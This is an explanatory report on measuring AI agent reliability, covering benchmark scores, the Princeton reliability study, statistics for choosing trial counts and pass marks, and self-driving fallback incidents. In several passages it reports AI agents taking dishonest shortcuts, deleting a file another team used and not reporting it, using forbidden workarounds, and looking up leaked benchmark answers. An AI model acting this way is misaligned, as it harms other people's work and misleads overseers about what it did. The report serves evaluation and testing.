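| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide for a buyer to choose between models with similar scores. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The company that made a model is a weak guide to its score, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

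In one scenario that comes close to a fault test, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent caused new harm and failed silently in the same run, yet a check of free space alone would have passed it. The benchmark mostly measures whether an agent takes a dishonest shortcut, though, not how it responds when a tool breaks. A shop could use a low rate of such shortcuts to shortlist models, but it would still have to run its own test of how they respond when the database is cut off.

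Microsoft AI has proposed a rule against this behaviour in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company opened to public consultation in September 2026. The code should guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). On the five-grade scale, this means a 2 is always better than a 5, however close the agent was to finishing.

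The hard part is telling whether an error comes from a rule or a breakdown. The shop wants the assistant to try the backup copy when the order database times out, but not to try three payments of €100 when the payment tool rejects €300. Both are workarounds, and the error messages may look alike. An assistant that stopped at every error would satisfy Microsoft's rule but send the staff hundreds of needless cases, so the shop has to list the alternatives the assistant may use and forbid all others.

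The tester can then run the two faults as a pair. In the first set of trials, the main database is down but the permitted backup works, so the assistant should recover. In the second, the payment tool rejects the request and only the forbidden tool would finish the job, so the assistant should stop and report. An assistant that always stops or always presses on will fail one of the two sets.

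## One set of agents tested on all three properties

Most tests of agents measure only one of the three properties, and each test uses its own models and tasks, so a buyer can't tell whether a single agent does well on all three. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure all three on the same agents. Their February 2026 preprint reported results for 14 models, and the final version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, covered 15. The scores are online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

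### Two benchmarks and five runs per task

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range in age from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the key. The researchers also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings, cancels flights or issues refunds. Software then compares the final database with the correct one.

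Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to 0, so the remaining differences between runs came from causes such as rounding and server load. They then changed one thing at a time. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A fault injector disrupted tool calls with a probability of 0.2, and another program renamed data fields and changed date formats.

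After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the logs and marked rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

Rabanser and colleagues group their twelve metrics into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The dimensions only partly match the three properties.

| Dimension | What it measures | Nearest property | What is missing |
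|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs agree in outcome, actions and cost | Reproducibility | Other providers, hardware and testers |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, new formats or paraphrases, divided by normal accuracy | Graceful failure | Whether the agent reports that it failed |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Calibrated confidence | Any source except stated confidence |
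| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Graceful failure | Human graders |

The biggest gap concerns silent failures, which the study doesn't count separately from failures that the agent reports.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average.

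### Accuracy rose more than reliability

These are the tracker's scores for seven of the agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. Higher is better in every column, and the calibration score is 1 minus ECE.

| Agent | Accuracy | Reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC | Faults | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
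| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

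Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. For example, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google.

The two scales aren't really comparable, though. Claude 3 Haiku failed five tasks out of six and still scored 0.69 for reliability, including 0.92 for robustness, so the newer agents had little room to improve on it. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, robustness and consistency each rose by 0.05, and predictability rose by 0.38. Almost four fifths of the gain in reliability therefore came from predictability, which is measured by the Brier score and depends heavily on accuracy.

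In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

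### The mistake in the consistency formula

Outcome consistency measures whether the five runs of a task agree on success or failure. The preprint's formula, which is also on Princeton University's *Methodology* page, gave each task a score of

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance of the results. (The formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

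Suppose four of five runs succeed. Then p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The sample variance divides by four instead of five, so it is 0.20. The score is 1 − 0.20/0.16, or −0.25, which the software clipped to 0. Any other mix of successes and failures also gives −0.25, so one failure in five runs scored the same as two. In effect, the formula measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

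Four readers independently reported the mistake. The corrected score is

(2p̂ − 1)²

which gives 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 for four successes in five and 0.04 for three. The blog post had reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The corrected averages on the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87, although the set of models has also changed.

Even the corrected score is a little too high when there are few runs, because chance makes some requests look steadier than they are. Assistant A, which has a 0.9 chance of success on every request, would score (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, over many runs. With five runs per request, it would average 0.71. An agent that succeeded half the time at random would average 0.20 instead of 0. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs per request.

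With five runs, multiplying (1 − outcome consistency score) by 0.625 estimates the share of tasks on which two runs would have different outcomes. For assistant A this gives 18%, as before. GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60 on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, so two runs would have different outcomes on about 25% of the questions. Its overall consistency also depended strongly on the kind of task, with 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

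Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of the GAIA questions correctly, yet it ties for the highest outcome consistency on that benchmark, 0.84, because it nearly always fails. Two failures count as agreement even if the agent gave different wrong answers. An agent with 12.9% accuracy can't have a long-run score below 0.55, however random its successes, while one with 50% accuracy can score 0.

Agents in the study chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.79 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.63 for consistency in their order. Varying the order may do no harm, but it makes an agent harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

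### Better calibration without better warnings

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration improved noticeably in recent models but discrimination didn't improve consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a calibration score of 0.80 but an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. Claude 3 Haiku has a much worse calibration score, 0.36, but a slightly better AUROC.

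A calibration score of 0.80 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it means an average gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An agent with 80% accuracy that claimed 100% confidence on every task would get 0.80 for calibration, 0.80 for predictability and 0.50 for AUROC. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 0.80, 0.81 and 0.54, so its confidence figures are hardly more useful than if they were all near 100%, though they may not be.

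The calibration score depends partly on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An overconfident agent's score rises when the agent becomes more accurate, even if its stated confidence stays the same. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89, with an AUROC of 0.74, but would have scored 0.71 by always claiming certainty. Claude models were generally the best calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA.

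On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved in newer models, but on GAIA it has stagnated or got worse. On GAIA, AUROC fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the calibration score rose from 0.63 to 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on τ-bench the agent gets clues about whether it has succeeded from the simulated customer's replies. An agent that handles a shop's refunds might benefit in the same way, but only if customers reply before it issues the refund.

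A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected that the wording of a prompt can influence stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues defend asking agents for their confidence as the only method available to people who use frontier models through standard interfaces. But confidence can also be estimated from agreement between runs, which requires only the model's output, and they already had five runs of every task. Comparing the two estimates would have shown whether the weak discrimination comes from the agents or from asking them for their confidence.

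The AUROC formula to reuse is the one on the *Methodology* page, which counts ties as half. The formula printed in the paper gives ties no credit, so an agent that always reported the same confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5.

### Few faults reached the agents

Eight of the 15 agents, including Claude 3 Haiku, averaged a perfect 1.00 in the fault test. The test was probably too easy to support Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion that models handle technical failures gracefully.

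In the published pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times before passing the fault to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent. With a fault rate of 0.2, the agent would encounter a fault in about 2% of its tool calls, and a task with ten calls would have a 19% chance of including at least one. If the experiments ran this way, most of the "faulty" runs contained no fault that the agent had to handle. This may also be why the results look so much better than those of Iannillo and Owotogbe, whose mostly permanent faults cut completion scores by 60%.

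GPT-5.2 is an exception, scoring 1.00 on τ-bench but only 0.62 on GAIA. Faults in 2% of calls can't easily explain a drop that large, so something else may have gone wrong in those runs.

Paraphrases lowered accuracy more. On GAIA, scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability there scored 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the questions were reworded. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request allows only a few sensible actions, while misreading a GAIA question can lead the agent to a completely different web search.

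The paper calls it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but not with new wording. But the comparison is uneven, because every task in the paraphrase test had new wording, while few tasks in the fault test had a visible fault. Some paraphrases may also have lost information. The published protocol removes paraphrases shorter than ten characters but doesn't include a check that the meaning is preserved. A team that reuses this test should have someone read the paraphrases before running it.

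Safety improved more clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.2 did so in 5%, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which is a concern for a refund assistant. The PREreview reviewer pointed out that these results depend on a language model judge, and that the study doesn't establish how reliable that judge is.

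### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy prohibited it from cancelling. Other tasks were ambiguous or involved changing flights on dates that had already passed.

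Such errors distort confidence scores as well as accuracy. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists an accuracy of 51.6%, a calibration score of 0.68 and an AUROC of 0.62 for the agent on all 50 tasks, and 67.7%, 0.81 and 0.75 on the 26 verified tasks. Before the shop blames its assistant for overconfidence, it should have a second employee check the high-confidence answers that were marked wrong.

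GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, although it was supposed to see only the question. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, and many agents went directly to websites that host copies of GAIA. The researchers removed the answers from the file and the name from the paths, and blocked common sites that host copies.

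An agent that looks up the answer will seem accurate, consistent and justifiably confident, so a leak can inflate all of these scores. The audit also found errors that hurt agents' performance, including a missing software component that made them fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet.

### Whether better models will make such tests unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability makes reliability measures redundant only at perfect accuracy, when an agent is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim 100% confidence. They say current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that below it, agents with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter. The tracker's results support this, since three agents with accuracies between 79% and 80% have AUROCs of 0.54, 0.65 and 0.66.

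In the blog post, they estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stopped mattering. A much lower accuracy could be enough for the refund assistant. At 99% accuracy, its errors would cost the shop about €500 per 1,000 requests instead of €5,000, and the shop, unlike the operator of an industrial plant, might reasonably decide that further tests weren't worth the money.

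The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is useless, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly when one of them fails. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users reweight or leave out the metrics that conflict with their purpose. This is sensible, but the overall score then means little to any particular buyer. The PREreview reviewer wanted guidance on choosing weights, because a bank cares far more about broken rules than about varying costs. The shop would do better to ignore the overall score and set a separate requirement for each metric it needs.

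The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and only one agent program for each. Running the agents at a temperature of 0 may also make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The τ-bench sample has only 26 tasks, so solving one more of them in every run raises accuracy by almost four percentage points.

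In late November 2026 the tracker also had no results for models newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it can't show whether the models released that autumn still have these weaknesses. Toloka, a company that sells AI training and testing data, offers a partial comparison in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. It ran 18 models five times on each of a set of routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in all five runs on 52% of tasks (pass^5), and reached about 60% on the most generous scoring. If that scoring required only one success in five runs, GPT-5.5 failed mostly on the same tasks each time, as assistant B does. Toloka used different tasks, so its results don't replicate the Princeton study.

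## Choosing the number of trials and the pass mark

A system can pass every trial of a small test and still fail often in service. Suppose a tester cuts off the order database during 100 different requests and the refund assistant never fails silently. An assistant that fails silently on 2% of such requests would still pass all 100 trials 13% of the time (0.98^100).

### The zero-failure rule

If each trial has a probability p of a silent failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out any rate that would produce the clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper limit, solves

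(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the tester can say that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000, below about 0.3%. No number of trials can show that the rate is zero.

To plan a test, the tester starts with the failure rate p and calculates the number of trials n. If the plan allows one failure, n has to satisfy (1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05.

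| To show a failure rate below | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The first testable requirement for the assistant's fallback was correct behaviour in at least 99 of 100 trials. One failure in 100 trials shows only that the failure rate is below 4.7%, with 95% confidence, so passing this test doesn't establish a rate of 1% or less.

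### Why five runs of 26 tasks are not 130 trials

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task rarely are. Assistant B, which always makes the same mistakes, would pass 299 timeout trials on a request it handles well, and the tester would learn only about that request.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, which gives 130 results per agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of them. Treating the results as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 130), or 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% error bar of 1.96 times that, or ±6.9 points. To correct for repeated runs, the tester multiplies the variance by the design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* attributes to Kish:

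design effect = 1 + ρ × (runs per task − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 0 for assistant A, whose errors are random, and 1 for assistant B. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each GAIA question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. With ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so the 130 results are equivalent to about 38 independent ones and the error bar grows to ±12.7 points. A single run of the 26 tasks would have given ±15.4, so the four extra runs of each task narrowed it only slightly. Even ±12.7 is probably too narrow, because according to *GYROval*, corrections of this kind understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups (here, tasks).

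This mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues print an error formula that divides by the total number of runs, a page before the formula that separates tasks from runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pooling repeated answers to a question violates the assumption that they are independent, and recommends averaging each question's results and computing the error from those averages.

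Different questions can also be related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The shop would have the same problem if forty of its requests were about one faulty batch of kettles.

The right error bar also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on the fixed questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the wider population of similar questions, as NIST's *New Report* page explains. For the agent with 130 results, the error bar for benchmark accuracy is only ±4.3 points, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. The simple formula's ±6.9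 points is wrong for both kinds of accuracy.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026) gives an interval of the first kind. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 did 26 engineering tasks three times each, and the 95% interval for its average score was 0.305 to 0.326. The analysis held the task set fixed, so a buyer can't use the interval to predict the model's score on other engineering tasks. Buyers almost always want generalized accuracy, because their customers' future requests will differ from past ones.

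### When to add tasks and when to add runs

Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = between-task variance / tasks + run-to-run variance / (tasks × runs per task)

Adding tasks reduces the error from differences between tasks and from differences between runs, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. If tasks differ five times as much as runs do, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each, for the same 400 runs. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise using every available task before repeating any. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) acknowledges that its original calculation set the wrong number, that of paired runs. It took the 36 tasks as given, although only more tasks would have made the study more sensitive.

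This advice assumes that a new task costs no more than another run, which is seldom true. For each new refund request, an employee has to work out the right decision, at a cost of perhaps €6, while another run might cost €0.25. The most precise result for a given budget then comes from

runs per task = √(cost of a new task / cost of a run × run-to-run variance / between-task variance)

With ρ = 0.6, the second ratio is 0.4/0.6, so the formula gives √(24 × 0.67), or 4 runs per request.

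Evaluators also need extra runs when the requirement is about repetition, as with pass^k or changed decisions. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on its page *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, although an evaluator can't measure consistency without several trials. The objection is right. Comments closed on 31 March, but international guidance from July still cites the draft, so NIST could still act on the objection.

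The final report by Keller and colleagues shows how to find out which kind of variation dominates by fitting a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. Language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. Compared with their results on formal logic problems, their results on word problems about tables varied less between runs but more between questions. A tester with a limited budget should therefore lean towards new questions for the table problems and could justify more runs for the logic problems. The method often gives narrower error bars, but only if its additional assumptions hold, so a shop is probably better off with the simpler formulas.

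### Where the pass mark comes from

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers statistical tests of how well neural networks withstand disturbances. It requires the tester to set the threshold before the assessment and to justify it with reference to the task and context of use, but it gives no threshold values. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026 and ISO still lists it as under development, so a contract that cites it should give the draft's date.

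The most defensible limit is based on the harm an error does. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a month, something breaks during 2% of them, each silent failure costs €50, and the owner will accept losing €10 a month to such failures. That allows one silent failure every five months, or 1% of faults. This limit stays valid when the technology changes, and anyone who disagrees with it can say which assumption is wrong. But the assumptions may be guesses, and some harms, such as an insulting letter, have no obvious price. The calculation can also produce a limit that no system meets or no affordable test can confirm.

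A shop could instead require the assistant to do at least as well as its employees or its old software. The shop would then not reject an improvement just because the new system is imperfect, and the draft standard also lets developers base a late threshold on a system's baseline performance. But few organisations have measured how well their own staff perform. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from AI institutes in nine countries and the EU, says that human baselines should also be statistically robust. If an employee decides 94 of 100 requests correctly, their true accuracy could be from 88% to 97%. Comparing averages also misses that ten employees make different mistakes, while an assistant can repeat the same mistake with every customer.

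The comparison needs fewer requests if the employees and the assistant decide the same ones. Suppose the assistant gets 900 of 1,000 requests right and the employees get 880, with 50 that only the assistant gets right and 30 that only the employees do. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a difference of 2 ± 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Miller's paired method, which uses the difference on each request, gives 2 ± 1.7, so the assistant is probably better.

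The third source is the score that the best systems reach. It shows a buyer whether any supplier can pass, and it pushes weak suppliers to improve. But it doesn't show whether the best system is good enough, and it changes with every release. The top score may also be partly luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten identical runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks, with scores from 28.8% to 32.4%. If the pass mark had been copied from the best run, the same agent would have failed in most of the others.

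The shop should base the limit on harm and use the other two as checks. If no system on the market can meet that limit, the shop can restrict what the assistant does, for example by letting it propose refunds but not pay them. Loosening the limit would not make the errors less harmful.

### Passing a bad system and failing a good one

A pass mark can let through a system that is too unreliable or reject one that is good enough. Suppose the shop wants to reject assistants that fail silently in 1% of faults and accept those that fail silently in 0.2%.

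| Trials | Silent failures allowed | Chance of passing the 1% assistant | Chance of failing the 0.2% assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 2% |
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 299 | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

With 299 trials, allowing one failure instead of none makes the test less likely to reject a good assistant but more likely to pass a bad one. Reducing both risks requires more trials. The zero-failure test protects the shop with the fewest trials, but it rejects nearly half of the good assistants, so the supplier has a reason to pay for a longer test.

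The draft standard counts a system as robust if its *measured* failure rate is below the threshold, but it sets no minimum number of trials. A system with no failures in ten trials would therefore meet a 1% threshold, even though an assistant that fails 20% of the time has an 11% chance of completing ten trials without a failure.

Repeating a test weakens it too. An assistant with a 5% chance of passing once has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A supplier that fails should have to change something before trying again, and the new test should use requests it hasn't seen. The tester should also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good has the same effect as repeating the test. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate how many items are needed to compare two systems, and it corrects the error bars for repeated runs.

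### Severe failures and realistic trials

An assistant scores 99.9% if it decides 999 requests correctly and, in the thousandth, sends one customer's bank details to another. Princeton University's comment notes that aircraft systems must meet a separate reliability target for each category of consequence. The shop should likewise set a separate limit for each type of severe failure and leave those failures out of every average.

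Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure rate is very low. To show that the assistant pays the wrong person less than once in 100,000 requests, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a wrong payment. It takes less work to make the failure impossible, with a payment tool that can send money only to the account that paid for the order. The tool is ordinary software, so the tester can check it directly.

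These calculations apply only to the population the tester drew the trials from. If the staff pick 1,000 requests that were easy to label, the result applies only to easy requests. The draft standard requires test data that represent the intended domain of use, and gives the example of a speech recogniser tested on equal numbers of men and women although 80% of its users are male. The International Network similarly advises that a test of a customer-facing application should approximate real usage in prompt format, interaction style and difficulty. For the shop, this means choosing recent requests at random, leaving in any typos, and sending them through the service that customers use.

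A fault test is a deliberate exception. The tester causes far more faults than would occur naturally, so the result is a rate per fault.

### A test plan for the refund assistant

The shop used its original 1,000 requests to choose the deferral threshold, so it needs new ones. It draws 1,000 at random from the last three months, with no more than one per customer, and the staff agree on the right decisions before the assistant sees the requests. A harm calculation gives the 1% limit for graceful failure. For reproducibility, suppose employees who decided old requests a second time changed 2% of their decisions. For confidence, suppose the best assistant the shop tried had a Brier score 22% below the score for giving the same confidence figure every time.

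| Property | Trials | What the tester counts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful failure | 780 of the requests, 130 for each of the six listed faults | Silent failures and new harm (grades 4 and 5) | No more than 3 |
| Reproducibility | All 1,000 requests, sent again three days later | Decisions that change between pay, refuse and hand over | No more than 12 |
| Calibrated confidence | The first run of all 1,000 requests | Brier score compared with a(1 − a), where a is the assistant's accuracy | At least 10% lower |

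An assistant that fails silently or causes new harm in 1% of these faults has a 4.8% chance of passing the first test, while one that does so in 0.2% has a 93% chance. The 1% is the rate across all six faults combined. For any single fault, 130 trials without such a failure show only that the rate is below 2.3%, so the tester should also report the results for each fault separately.

The second test keeps the pass mark from the shop's contract but uses a longer gap between runs. An assistant that changes 0.8% of its decisions passes about 94% of the time.

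The third mark rules out the assistant that states 90% confidence in every answer, which would pass a limit on ECE. The version with 98%, 90% and 85% almost certainly fails too. The version with 97% and 62% should pass easily, since its measured result would typically vary by only three or four points around 22%.

The test has three further conditions to close loopholes. The assistant's proposed decision must be right on at least 880 requests in each full run, and the assistant must decide at least 60% of requests itself. The assistant fails the whole test if it makes a single payment to the wrong person or pays any refund twice. Even if no such payments occur in the test, their rate in normal use could be as high as about 0.3%, so the shop keeps the block in the payment tool.

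The plan takes 2,780 runs, which cost about €700 at €0.25 each. Labelling the requests costs at least €6,000, slightly more than the €5,000 that the assistant's errors would cost each month if it acted on every request. The draft standard calls for regular checks on fresh data while the system is in use, more often where the risk is higher. The shop could label 100 new requests a month for these checks and repeat the full test whenever the supplier changes the model.

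## Sectors where one of the properties is already binding

The shop can hold its supplier to this test plan only through a contract, but in a few sectors a public authority already requires one of the three properties. Vehicle regulators require automated cars to have a safe fallback. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires some AI-based medical software to give reproducible results. US government agencies' contracts for language models must include a requirement to acknowledge uncertainty.

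### Stopping on a motorway

When an automated car can't continue its trip, its fallback is to stop. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition, which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. The car may need to stop because of a mechanical breakdown, a fault in the driving system or a driver who doesn't respond to a request to take over. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains that the term covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. A car stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on can qualify, though most people would consider that risky.

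The longest-standing UN rule on this is Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive on motorway-type roads while a driver stays available to take over. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version capped the systems' speed at 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

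*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), specifies what an automated driving system must do when it reaches its limits. It must first ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres.

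The manufacturer must demonstrate all this to a technical service, a test laboratory that works for the national approval authority. If the car fails, the authority refuses approval, and the manufacturer can't sell the system in countries that require approval. The authority can also withdraw approval later if production cars don't match the approved type.

The numbers mostly protect the drivers behind from an abrupt stop. They don't measure how dangerous the stopping place is, and a car can comply by stopping in its own lane. That may be tolerable on a motorway, which has no junctions or pedestrians. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU approval rules for vehicles with no driver. These rules require the vehicle to stop in the safest place possible given the traffic and the road, which is a better aim but much harder to measure.

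### The Cruise car that pulled over

Two incidents in San Francisco show what can go wrong with a fallback on city streets. Neither the UN nor the EU rules applied there. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without government approval of the design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards, and California issues permits for driverless cars.

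On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. In the recall notice that NHTSA cites, Cruise blamed its collision-detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

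Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane could cause another crash. This run is a 5 on the five-grade scale because the fallback caused new harm, although a tester who counted how often the cars cleared the lane would have marked it as a success. The right response depended on knowing that a person was under the car, which the car had failed to recognise. A fallback often has to run just after a system has misread its situation, so it should rely on that reading as little as possible.

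Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases, as Krisher (2023) reported. California regulators had already found that the cars endangered the public, and Cruise had suspended driverless operations across the country. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with NHTSA. The penalty was for incomplete reporting rather than for the fallback, because two of Cruise's reports on the crash had left out what happened after the impact, including the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

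### The Waymo cars that stayed put

Stopping can also be the wrong choice. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped before a junction with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo, which had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, suspended its service that evening. In an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

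Waymo's cars are programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it has chosen the safest action, the company explained in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the cars waited in the street for answers. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks.

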